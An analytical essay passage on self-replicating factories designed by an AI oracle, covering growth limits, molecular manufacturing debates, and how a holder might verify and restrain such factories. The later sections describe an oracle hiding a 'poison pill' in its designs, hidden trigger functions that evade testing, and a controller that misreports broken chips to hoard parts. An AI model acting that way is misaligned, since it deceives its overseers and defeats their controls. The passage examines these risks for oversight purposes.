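*The Kelvin Limit* (2026) describes a calculation by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith that this added heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water at about 22,000 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level in 67 years if it grew 15% a year, the recent rate for AI data centres, or in a little over 14 years if it doubled every year.

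People would have to stop long before that. A simple balance of incoming and outgoing heat gives one degree of warming at roughly 1,700 terawatts, and melting ice and extra water vapour would cause the same warming at a lower level. A nuclear-powered world economy that doubled every year would reach 1,700 terawatts in less than seven years.

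## Could molecular manufacturing offer a faster start?

Small machines copy themselves faster than large ones, and the smallest machines anyone has proposed would have gears and arms a few thousand atoms in size. Molecular manufacturing is the proposed use of such machines to build products with atomic precision by placing molecules one after another. An oracle's holder might want a molecular factory because it could double in hours instead of months, and because its seed might be a few drops of liquid in a laboratory rather than a 100-tonne plant that crews have to install. But nobody has built a molecular factory, and experts have long disagreed about whether anyone could.

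### Drexler's assembler

The idea goes back to 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that a machine shop could build a quarter-size copy of itself, which would then build a quarter-size copy of its own, and so on. Fifteen rounds would shrink a metre to a nanometre, which is a few atoms across. Freitas and Merkle quote his warnings that looseness in the tools would get worse at every step unless the operator corrected it, and that tiny parts stick together. Engineers have since made very small machines, but none that can build smaller ones. In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso built a working car 4.8 millimetres long from 24 parts. Workers assembled it by hand with a micromanipulator, each car cost more than a full-sized luxury model, and a trace of oil on the wheel bearings made the car seize up.

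The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed starting with molecules instead. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the assembler, a device that would guide chemical reactions by using an arm to carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot. Chemists ordinarily let molecules collide at random in a flask, and pick ingredients and temperatures that make most of the collisions useful.

The magazine feature *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), which printed letters between Drexler and his best-known critic, shows how a tool might add carbon to an object. The tool holds a carbon fragment by a double bond and pushes it into the object until the fragment bonds there too. A quarter turn then breaks one half of the double bond, and a pull breaks the other half, leaving the fragment attached to the object.

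*Engines of Creation* also gives a rough estimate of copying time. Drexler supposed that an assembler with all its supporting equipment would contain about a billion atoms and could place a million atoms a second. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them.

The result depends on how fast each tool works and how much other machinery it needs, such as computers, conveyors and casing. Changing either makes a large difference:

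| Atoms in the whole system for each working tool | Copying time at a million atoms a second | Copying time at a thousand atoms a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 3.6 billion | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 100 billion | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1 trillion | 12 days | 32 years |

A ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells, adds up to about 20 amino acids a second in bacteria. An amino acid has 10 to 25 atoms, so a ribosome places a few hundred atoms a second, which is slower than even the rate in the last column. Fast-growing bacteria still double in under an hour because each contains tens of thousands of ribosomes.

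Drexler's figure of a million steps a second comes from theory. He argued in his letters that a tool could work that fast, as reliably as a computer switches, by holding molecules in the best position to react. Small lathes work faster than large ones, and he also extended that rule to molecules. If moving parts shrink a millionfold, they can move a million times as often, and a factory can produce a million times as much for its weight. By that rule, if a metre-wide machine took a year to produce its own weight, a version a thousandth of a millimetre wide would take 32 seconds.

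By 2003 Drexler preferred a nanofactory, a fixed factory small enough to fit on a desk, citing his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the physics. Its smallest devices would join molecules into tiny parts, and conveyors would carry these to larger devices, which would join them into still larger parts, until the product was big enough to pick up. Computers would control every step. A nanofactory could build another nanofactory, but no free-roaming machines would copy themselves, so a runaway population would be less likely.

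*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI, says that machines of the kind described in Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* could double every hour, and calls this estimate conservative. The estimate is conservative about the physics, because Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse rather than the best ones possible. But it assumes that somebody has found a way to build the machines and that all their parts work together.

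A nanofactory would also need few imports. The same tools could make its gears, motors and computers, mostly from carbon and hydrogen, so it wouldn't need a separate chip plant or dozens of scarce metals. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists a nanofactory's main supplies as a simple fuel such as natural gas or propane, small amounts of a few other elements, electricity and cooling.

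Limits on those supplies would soon end the hourly doubling. After about 28 hours, a one-kilogram nanofactory and its copies would need natural gas faster than the world extracts it. The holder would gain most from the first day or so, when the machines' total mass could grow from a kilogram to thousands of tonnes using purchased fuel and power.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. He made two objections in a 2001 *Scientific American* article. The first was that, to steer a reaction, an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom near the reacting spot, and the fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. "There's not that much room," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. The second was that the fingers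 would be sticky. An atom would bond to the finger that carried it and might not come off.

Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter that his assemblers had no such fingers. Like enzymes and ribosomes, they would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms don't need holding because they are already bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he questioned what it could build. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that water would destroy, and no living thing makes steel, aluminium or crystals of silicon. He also asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one. If Drexler meant a new enzyme-like chemistry that didn't need water, Smalley asked him to describe it.

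Drexler replied that his proposed nanofactory would be mechanical, with no enzymes or living cells and no liquid to carry molecules. Its conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in a clean, dry space, and since the molecules couldn't wander, most unwanted reactions would never start. Computers and spare parts would deal with errors and breakdowns, as they do in ordinary factories.

In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Atoms shift in many directions at once during a reaction, and an arm controls only a few of these movements. An enzyme succeeds because a large group of atoms surrounds the reacting molecules and guides them. He expected the reactions an arm could perform reliably to make "a very, very short list".

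Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes are molecular machines that build things precisely without controlling each atom separately. Smalley also overstated how far water limits biology. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, points out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in watery surroundings. But Smalley made a good point about the list of reactions, because an assembler that could add carbon to a flat diamond surface but not to an edge or a corner couldn't build its own arm. Drexler's calculations suggested that the list was long enough, but Smalley knew from his experience as a chemist how reactions go wrong, and neither had an experiment that settled the question.

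### The 2006 review

Congress had asked for the review in 2003, the year of the letters. It wanted to know whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join into structures on their own, could be used for manufacturing. The committee answered that industry already used it for materials and simple devices. It also considered machines like Drexler's, which Congress had not asked about.

The committee explained that self-assembly alone wouldn't be enough for complicated products, because it can't correct mistakes. Suppose each join between two parts has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. An object with a thousand joins will almost always come out perfect, but one with a billion joins, like Drexler's assembler, would contain about a thousand mistakes. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by checking parts and throwing out the bad ones.

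The committee found Drexler's proposals hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. He based his arguments on accepted science, but the tools needed to build his machines didn't exist, and calculating that a structure would be stable isn't enough to work out how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such machines could perform, how often they would fail, how fast they would work or how much energy they would waste. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

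For comparison, the review mentioned Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and present-day studies of space elevators, cables from the ground into orbit that nobody has built. Epoch AI also cites Tsiolkovsky, as an example of how well this kind of reasoning can work, since a rocket reached space 41 years after his paper.

### What laboratories have made

The most direct evidence comes from scanning probe microscopes, which can push or pick up single atoms with a very sharp tip. According to the National Research Council, by 2006 researchers had used such a microscope to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, and others had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. Most of the other experiments moved loosely attached metal atoms on very cold, smooth metal.

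Researchers have since positioned more atoms. In 2016 Sander Otte's group at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data by sliding chlorine atoms between neighbouring positions on a copper surface, using one atom for each of about 8,000 bits. The copper had to stay at about −196 °C. A gram of carbon contains about 50,000 billion billion atoms, so even at Drexler's speed of a million a second, one tip would take more than a billion years to place them. Tips are useful for learning which reactions work, but making anything large would require an enormous number of them. This is why Drexler's plan needs machines that copy themselves.

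Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, an attempt to follow that plan. They hoped to reach large-scale parallel assembly by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030, according to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), an investigation by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational. The project never reached the experiments that would have answered Smalley, but it was short of money, so its lack of progress doesn't prove that the plan was impossible.

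Chemists have had more success copying structures in water. In 2017 a New York University team including Nadrian Seeman and Paul Chaikin reported rafts of folded DNA that copied a pattern. Loose rafts attached to a parent in the same arrangement, ultraviolet light bonded them to one another, and heat released the finished copy. One pattern became more than seven million in 24 cycles, nearly doubling each time. The researchers supplied ready-made rafts, as Penrose had supplied his wooden blocks.

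In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a simple molecular synthesizer, a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a thread, picked up three amino acids in order and joined them into a chain. Adding each link took hours, and the machine could run only once because the ring came off the end of the thread. About a billion billion of these machines working in parallel made a few milligrams of product.

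Protein design has advanced furthest. In 2025 Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute reported enzymes they had designed by computer for a standard test reaction. The best one catalysed the reaction about 30 times a second, which is comparable to natural enzymes, without the long rounds of laboratory screening used to improve earlier designs. This is good evidence that calculation can replace some experiments. But the enzyme only speeds up one reaction in water. It doesn't carry anything to a chosen place, and it can't be programmed to make something else next.

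### Starting from ordered molecules

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky suggested that turning the oracle's design into a machine that can copy itself might take almost no human work.

Yudkowsky reasoned that a superintelligence able to predict how proteins fold and fit together could design a set of them that would combine into a crude builder. Companies that make biological molecules to order would supply them, and one person would mix them. The builder would accept instructions and make a better builder, and the process would repeat until it produced machines like Drexler's. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI system acting on its own, but an oracle's holder could follow the same route openly, with a paid technician and a rented laboratory.

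The order of the steps makes sense. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, proteins make poor building material because the forces that fold them are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. But they can produce stronger materials, as they do when cells make bone and wood. The article also explains that evolution wouldn't have produced a general-purpose molecular arm even if one were easy to make, because evolution keeps only what is useful at each stage and a partly formed arm would be useless. Drexler had proposed a similar route in 2003, starting with molecular machines in liquid and using them to get more control over each later stage. He expected it to take a large, coordinated engineering project.

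Most researchers who study fast industrial growth don't expect it to start with molecular, or atomically precise, manufacturing. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill put it third, after a period when AI systems direct human workers and then one when robots build robots. On that view, it would speed up an industry that was already replicating, so the holder would still have to build an ordinary seed factory first.

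### Could anyone design it without experiments?

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay from an online forum, argues that no AI system, however intelligent, could get from a design to a working machine in one step. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have measured how every chip on it behaves. Nobody has measured the parts of a nanomachine, because nobody has made them. The laws of physics governing the parts are known, but calculating a large machine's behaviour directly from those laws would take far too much computing, so engineers rely on approximations checked against experiments.

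The most discussed reply, apparently from Yudkowsky himself, was that sceptics had said much the same about proteins in 2008, when they claimed that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a protein folds. AlphaFold 2, a far less capable AI system, later learned to predict most protein structures from a database of known ones. Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of proteins specially chosen to make this easy. A designer can choose such proteins because it can avoid any molecule it doesn't understand.

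AlphaFold is a good argument against trusting a general feeling that a problem is too complicated, but it also supports the sceptics. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and no similar collection exists for machines that place molecules. The essay's author also pointed out that all proteins use the same small set of building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape doesn't tell you everything it does. Another commenter noted that AlphaFold is still unreliable for some parts of proteins, such as long loops.

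The two sides also disagree about simulation. One of the essay's critics argued that nobody needs to simulate a whole machine. Chemists have approximate methods that predict the behaviour of small molecules fairly well with a tiny fraction of the computation an exact calculation needs. A designer could simulate each basic part carefully, then treat it as a block with known properties, as chip designers do with transistors. That would work if the parts behaved the same together as alone. titotal reports that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. This would limit how many parts an oracle could check, though better methods could cut the time.

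Another critic quoted Drexler's argument, from his later book *Radical Abundance*, that engineers can often make their ignorance harmless. Nobody can predict the swirls in a water pipe, but the tap still works, and a wing made thicker than necessary stays on even if the calculations are slightly wrong. Drexler also wrote that engineers don't calculate the strength of a particular steel but pull a sample until it breaks. I think this helps the sceptics more, since a safety margin is only useful if you know roughly how wrong you might be, and you usually learn that from tests.

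*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same website as the article on proteins, accepts that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for some results. Its example is a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But the article argues that a clever designer could shorten the waiting too, by finding answers in old data, running many tests at once, or building a device that works whichever of the designer's ten best guesses is right.

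The article's main example is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new observations during the solar eclipse of May 1919, more than three years after Einstein completed it. Careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it by then, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before. Nanomachines are a harder case because their designer would need thousands of particular facts about molecules that nobody has yet made, whereas Einstein needed one general law and the measurements that supported it already existed.

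### How errors add up

Recent work on protein design gives some idea of how quickly errors compound. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies its AI model designed bound to their intended targets with no earlier rounds of testing, compared with 68% of small, simple proteins. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a designer can do much better by choosing easy cases.

Suppose a crude builder needed ten new proteins, each with a 68% chance of working. If the holder ordered one version of each, all ten would work only about 2% of the time. With three versions of each, the chance of getting at least one working version of every protein would rise to 72%, if failures were independent. Somebody would then have to test the versions to find the working ones, or try up to 59,049 combinations.

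The failures may not be independent, however. Chai Discovery tried up to 20 antibodies against each of 52 targets. If each antibody had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 attempts should produce at least one success for about 97% of the targets, but only half had one. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Sticking to a target is also simpler than moving a molecule to the right place and releasing it.

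Needing experiments wouldn't rule out molecular manufacturing for an oracle's holder, who would run them willingly. The essay against one-step design was about an AI system working against the people in charge of it, who could delay it for years by refusing to run its experiments. For a holder, the delay would depend mainly on how many rounds of experiments have to happen one after another, because each round may depend on the result of the last. Chai Discovery's cycle of designing, making and testing took just under two weeks. At two weeks a round, 20 rounds would take nine months, 100 would take nearly four years, and 1,000 would take 38 years.

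Automation could shorten the rounds and reduce the staff. In a 2018 talk quoted under the essay, the biologist Dan Gibson described a machine that turned digital files into DNA and proteins in a day or two without human help. At two days a round, 1,000 rounds would take five and a half years, about as long as building the seed factory in the earlier examples. But finding out why a molecule didn't work is harder to automate than making it.

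Nobody has a good estimate of how many rounds it would take. Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that writers on AI often predict molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of superhuman AI, yet almost none work out how hard it would be to develop. It suggests choosing one specific technology, stating the number of AI workers and the equipment they can use, and then estimating the time. Even the essay's critics were unsure. One leaned towards thinking that a superintelligence could design working nanomachines without doing any experiments of its own, but wouldn't bet either way at even odds.

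A fairly cheap experiment could narrow the disagreement. An AI system would use only published data to design about ten new proteins that had to work together, for example to carry a harmless molecule to a chosen spot on a surface and attach it there. An independent laboratory would make and test them, giving the AI no results until the end. If such sets usually worked on the first attempt, even as the number of proteins grew, Yudkowsky's route would look much more plausible. If each protein worked alone but the sets kept failing, the missing facts would be about how the proteins interact, and the holder should plan for many rounds of design and testing.

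Success in water still wouldn't answer Smalley's objections. To do that, someone would have to use a tool to place carbon atoms in a dry vacuum thousands of times in a row, at edges and corners as well as on flat surfaces, and compare the errors with Drexler's predictions.

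## Can the holder check and command a factory it did not design?

The oracle's plans, whether for steel machines or molecular ones, will probably be too long and unfamiliar for the holder's staff to have drawn up themselves. The plans may contain honest mistakes. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also warns that an oracle with aims of its own could hand over brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside. The holder has to check whether the design does what the oracle claims, and then keep command of the factory once it starts to multiply.

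### What people can test

The simplest checks are arithmetic. Suppose the plans include a furnace that produces 100 tonnes of iron a month. The most common iron ore is 70% iron even when pure, so the furnace needs at least 143 tonnes of it a month. If the plans supply only 120, they contain an error that a chemistry student could find. Engineers can draw up the same balance for every element and for energy, and even a clever designer can't get round it. But a factory whose plans balance can still fail for other reasons, such as a stuck valve.

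People can also simulate the factory, or build one of its lathes, run it for a month and measure what it makes. The best test is for staff to supervise the factory as it builds its first copy, weigh everything that goes in, and take some of the copy apart. This tests both the machines and the connections between them, and shows how long copying takes.

The delay matters most for fast factories. If each generation had to wait three months for inspection, a factory that copied itself in a year would take 15 months to double. One that copied itself in five weeks would take about 18 weeks, more than three times as long as without inspection. Inspecting every copy would also require twice as many inspectors each generation, so the holder would soon have to inspect only a sample.

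Supervising one copy of the factory reveals little about rare events. Suppose a furnace of this design explodes once in 1,000 years on average. Someone who watches one factory for a year has about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing this. With 1,000 factories, an explosion happens about once a year, and with a million, about every nine hours. The factories would also be nearly identical, so a cold winter that cracked a seal in one might crack the same seal in all of them. Some problems arise only when there are many factories, as when fifty draw cooling water from a river that can supply ten.

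Control software is harder to test because a hidden function could be set to activate only on a particular date or in the thousandth factory, so nothing people did to the first copy would trigger it.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes testing a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them, so that the oracle can't behave well just for the test. If the holder tested 1,000 randomly chosen parts this way and all passed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the parts were bad. This protects well against general carelessness but poorly against a single planted fault, because in a design with 100,000 parts, a sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including the faulty one.

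The same paper suggests putting a question to several different oracles that can't communicate, since they would all have to come up with the same lie to deceive the holder. Two honest oracles would probably design different factories, so comparing their plans wouldn't help much, but the holder could ask each to look for faults in the other's plan. The paper says checks of this kind are probably too uncertain to rely on.

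### Is checking a machine easier than designing it?

Some people are more hopeful, because many problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. *Will we survive if AI solves engineering before deception*, a post on LessWrong, discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many versions of an algorithm, scores them automatically and improves the best ones. This works where a computer can check an answer with little computation, as with new ways to multiply matrices. The post suggests that good enough physics simulations could make mechanical engineering "cheap to verify" too. An AI system could then search through designs until it found machines that replicate.

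A reader who had worked in manufacturing doubted this, and described a robot that loaded parts into a computer-controlled cutting machine. A hose washed the metal chips away with coolant. If the hose pointed slightly the wrong way, chips piled up over several hours until the robot couldn't place the next part properly. Vibration or a knock during an inspection could move a hose that was right at first. Predicting the pile-up would require simulating how chips break off each kind of metal, perhaps down to the atoms. The cutting edge also wears slowly, so a simulation that was perfect at the start would become inaccurate.

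The post's author replied by separating two kinds of error. In a conceptual error, the simulation leaves out a real effect, so the design fails. In an accuracy error, the simulation includes the effect but gets its size slightly wrong. Designers can guard against accuracy errors by testing each design in many versions of the simulation, with different values for friction and stiffness, and keeping only the designs that work in every version.

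This is a sensible remedy for inaccuracy, but varying the friction won't reveal a pile of chips if the simulation leaves chips out. The author gave a 50% chance that simulations without crippling omissions would arrive in time. The reader from manufacturing declined to give a number, but thought most of the difficulty lay instead in making things cheaply and making them last for years despite dust, water and falls.

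Automatic search could make omissions more dangerous, because it keeps whatever scores best and a design can score well by depending on a mistake in the simulator. A simulator written by the same oracle would also be a poor check on the oracle's design.

The disagreement extends beyond factories. The discussion of *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, another LessWrong post, is about whether people can usually tell if a product is any good, and uses air conditioners as one example. A portable air conditioner with a single hose cools the air in front of it and blows hot air out of the window. Warm air leaks into the house through gaps elsewhere to replace what it blows out. The owner feels the cold draught but may never notice that the leak wastes some of the cooling.

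The holder of a factory design would be in a similar position. Confirming that the factory makes good lathes, at the promised speed and from the promised ore, should take far less work than designing it. But the optimists' argument doesn't cover confirming that the factory does nothing else, because a simulator can only test for what somebody thought to measure.

### A flaw that isn't in the plans

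Reading the plans carefully might seem to solve this. The programmer Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why it might not.

People write programs as source code, which they can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a computer runs. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so people used each version to translate the next. Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it translated the program for logging in to a computer, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user.

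Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. Thompson therefore made a second addition, which recognised when the compiler was translating a clean copy of itself and inserted both additions into the result. After translating the altered source code once, he could delete both additions from it, and they would still return in every new compiler, with "no trace in source anywhere". The second addition had to carry a description of itself in order to insert itself, which is the trick behind the quine.

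According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes about the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had tried this inside his own organisation. Colleagues caught it because a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it translated itself. When they investigated and rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, they removed the flaw without meaning to. *Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post, cites two later cases in which malicious code spread through programming tools, Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

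A self-replicating factory could pass on a flaw in the same way. In von Neumann's scheme, a fault in the parent machine normally disappears in the next generation, because the parent builds its offspring from a sound description. But suppose the first factory's controller installs the software in its offspring and adds a hidden function each time. Every later factory will have that function, even though the plans the holder's engineers approved are sound.

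A factory can pass a hidden fault to its copies without anyone intending it. If the first factory's master gauge is two hundredths of a millimetre short, and each factory makes the next one's gauges by comparing them with its own, every part in every copy will come out slightly small and still pass inspection. The drawings are correct throughout, and the error shows only when somebody tries to fit a bearing bought elsewhere or measures a part with an outside instrument.

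An outside comparison also works for software. The computer scientist David Wheeler developed one called diverse double-compiling. The tester takes the source code of the suspect compiler, translates it with an unrelated compiler, and uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing beyond its source code, the final version should match it bit for bit. A hidden addition will appear as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same one. The holder could check the factory's control programs this way, using tools the oracle did not help make.

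The method is weaker for hardware. An outside machine shop could make some parts from the same drawings for comparison, but no two pieces of metal match exactly, so inspectors would have to accept small differences. Thompson also warned that hidden flaws get harder to find at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor. A holder worried about that could buy ordinary chips instead of letting the factory make its own, but would then depend on a chip supplier.

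The method doesn't help with an AI controller, because it relies on source code that people can read and approve, whereas an AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Testers have to judge the model mainly by what it does. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

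### Runaway replication

A factory can work exactly as its designers intended and still be impossible to stop. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which has the same name as Carl Feynman's machine. In the story, a network of automatic factories keeps expanding after a war because the survivors have no way to tell it that the war is over. Each factory stays within its own area, as its builders intended, but nothing limits the network as a whole, which has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

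The physicist Freeman Dyson was more optimistic in a 1972 lecture. He imagined a single "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens, always under human control. But he thought the technology offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster" if used unwisely.

How dangerous this is depends on how quickly people would notice. If an inspector visits once a month, a stock of factories that doubles every year will grow by 6% between visits, and one that doubles every five weeks will grow by about 80%. In both cases somebody can still cut the power or block the road. Molecular machines that doubled every hour could double hundreds of times between visits if they found enough material, which is why most writing on runaway replication is about them. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and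 reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario now known as grey goo.

Freitas and Merkle also quote a reply from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group. The Center says grey goo would need five abilities in one tiny package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and following a full set of plans, digesting whatever chemicals it met, and building copies from the results. A desktop nanofactory needs only some of these, because it stays in place and its owner supplies purified ingredients.

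Drexler came to think that free-roaming replicators were unnecessary. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised its message, that systems which don't copy themselves offer a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. The paper's design still allowed exponential growth, because one nanofactory could build another, but no single machine inside the factory could find its own energy, gather its own materials and copy itself.

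The same position appears in guidelines that the Foresight Institute began to draft at a workshop in Monterey, California, in 1999. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that has the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself. He argues that useful factories don't need such devices. Specialised tools can share the work, as in Drexler's nanofactory, and a machine pulled out of the line would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

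A machine that has to carry its own plans, process its own raw materials and move around is larger and more complicated than one that only fits gears, so it takes longer to copy. For anyone who can buy power and purified ingredients, the simpler, safer design is probably also faster to copy.

An oracle's holder is less likely to be satisfied with it, because the holder hoped to avoid those purchases. The first Foresight principle for developers is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Lackner and Wendt's desert machines, which were meant to run on dirt and sunlight, would break that rule if anyone enlarged or shrank them. Outsiders have less power to stop a factory as it gets closer to complete closure.

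### Restraints and what they cost

**A withheld component.** The holder can keep the factory from making one essential part (a "vitamin"), such as its control chips, and supply that part separately. The part should be one that wears out, because withholding a part that lasts would stop new factories but leave existing ones running.

The restraint fails if the factory finds a substitute, takes chips out of scrapped machines, or builds up a hidden store. Suppose each new factory needs 100 chips, and each time the controller falsely reports that five extra chips broke during installation. After 20 factories, it has enough chips for one that nobody ordered. The holder could prevent this by demanding the broken chips back. The restraint also limits growth, as dependence on any imported part does.

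In the **broadcast architecture** that Freitas and Merkle describe, the replicating machine carries no plans and no computer. It receives its instructions one at a time from outside, so it is a remote-controlled tool and stops when the signal stops. This is a great advantage over an off switch, which works only if the order to stop gets through. Dick's survivors could have stopped a broadcast network by sending it no instructions.

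Leaving out the computer also makes the machine simpler to copy. *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* compares a robot arm that has only a receiver for broadcast instructions with a system of about 100 specialised molecular mills, each an assembly line for gears, shafts or other parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a related scheme called exponential assembly, in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, doubling their number repeatedly until the surfaces are full. The parts, power and control signals all come from outside.

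One signal can direct millions of arms if they are all doing the same thing with parts in known positions. Full-sized factories on different terrain would each have their own jams and crooked castings, so each would have to send back pictures and receive its own instructions. The holder would then need more computers as the number of factories grew. An outside computer that could clear unfamiliar jams would also be an AI controller, with all the problems of testing one.

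Broadcast control fails if a machine can record the instructions and play them back later, or if an outsider can send false ones. Encryption makes false instructions much harder to send, but it doesn't prevent jamming, which would stop every factory for as long as it lasted.

**Error-detecting instructions.** If a factory does carry its own plans, a small copying error might produce a slightly different factory that still works. If the new version copies itself faster, its descendants will eventually outnumber the rest, and the population will have begun to evolve. The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the plans so that any copying error turns them into nonsense. A simpler method is to attach a short code calculated from the plans, and have the factory recalculate it and build only if the result matches. With a 64-digit binary code, a random error has less than one chance in ten billion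 billion of going unnoticed.

Such codes protect the plans but not the machine that reads them. They would preserve any mistake that was in the plans from the start, and they wouldn't detect a flaw like Thompson's, which doesn't change the plans. Checking takes almost no time. The main drawback is that factories can't adapt their own plans to a new site or improve them with experience. People therefore have to approve each change, and much of the growth from learning depends on frequent changes.

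A factory fixed to its foundations can't move, and if every copy needs a new site, the holder can decide whether to provide one. This restraint is weak if the factory also makes diggers and trucks, because it could use them to prepare a site itself. NASA's lunar factory was supposed to expand in place.

If the factory's power comes from outside, the holder can shut it down by cutting the supply. In Binder's solar design, bringing power from 1,000 kilometres away instead of generating it on site lengthens the shortest doubling time from 10 days to 16. The holder must also keep the factory from making solar panels, which it could use to power itself. And somebody has to be willing to cut the power. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that they wouldn't dare turn it off, and a factory that made most of a country's food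 or weapons would be just as hard to shut down.

The guidelines also propose recording every copy and building expiry dates into the machines. An expiry date could limit a line of factories to ten generations, or 1,024 factories, until the holder renewed it. But if the factory's own software kept the records and the clock, a flaw in that software could corrupt both.

### Who designs the restraints?

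Jacobstein writes that several layers of controls can make a replicator arbitrarily safe. If four restraints each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all four would fail in one case in 10,000. But if one controller counts the chips, decrypts the instructions, checks the plans and operates the power switch, a single flaw can defeat all four, and the combined risk is then close to 10%.

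He also admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. He has terrorists and other outsiders in mind, and recommends monitoring systems that would work like an immune system, though he notes that an attacker might turn these against their owners. An oracle's holder could have a worse problem, because the oracle, which might itself be the adversary, would have designed the controls.

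The practical answer is to get at least one restraint from a source other than the factory's designer. It should be simple enough for an ordinary engineer to understand completely, such as a mechanical breaker on the power line that no software can close. The holder would then need people to guard the breaker and open it when ordered, perhaps only a few dozen at each site, but the total would grow with the number of sites. A single breaker on a line shared by all the factories would need far fewer guards, but whoever captured it could shut down every factory at once.

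## Who would gain power from self-replicating production?

The people guarding the factories' power breaker would have some control over them. So would a government that can refuse a permit, a chip maker that can refuse an order, and a court that can decide somebody else owns the machines. Most of these powers weaken as the factories multiply.

### Who could claim control?

Suppose a company holds the oracle, and an investor pays for and owns the first factory. The company is in the stronger position at first, because the investor needs the oracle to correct faults in the design. Once the factory's AI controllers can correct faults themselves, the investor no longer needs the company, unless the controllers take orders only from the company.

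The investor legally owns the factory, but it is less certain who owns its copies. The owner of a cow normally owns her calves, and a court might treat a factory's copies the same way. But in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an Indiana farmer could not grow new generations of Monsanto's patented soybeans without permission, even though he had bought the beans lawfully. By the same reasoning, a holder with a patent on the factory could forbid the investor to let it replicate. However, American courts have ruled that an inventor must be human. A design that came entirely from an oracle might therefore get no patent, and the holder would have to rely on secrecy.

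| Claimant | What gives them leverage | When they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the oracle | Can get faults in the design corrected | When the controllers can fix faults, or somebody else has an equally good oracle |
| Owner of the factory | Legal title to the machines | When courts can no longer enforce it |
| Builders and technicians | Can strike, leak the plans or damage the work | When the factory can copy itself without them |
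| Suppliers of missing parts | Can refuse to sell | When the factory makes the parts itself |
| Host state | Controls land, power, permits and police | When it depends on the factories, or their holder has more force |
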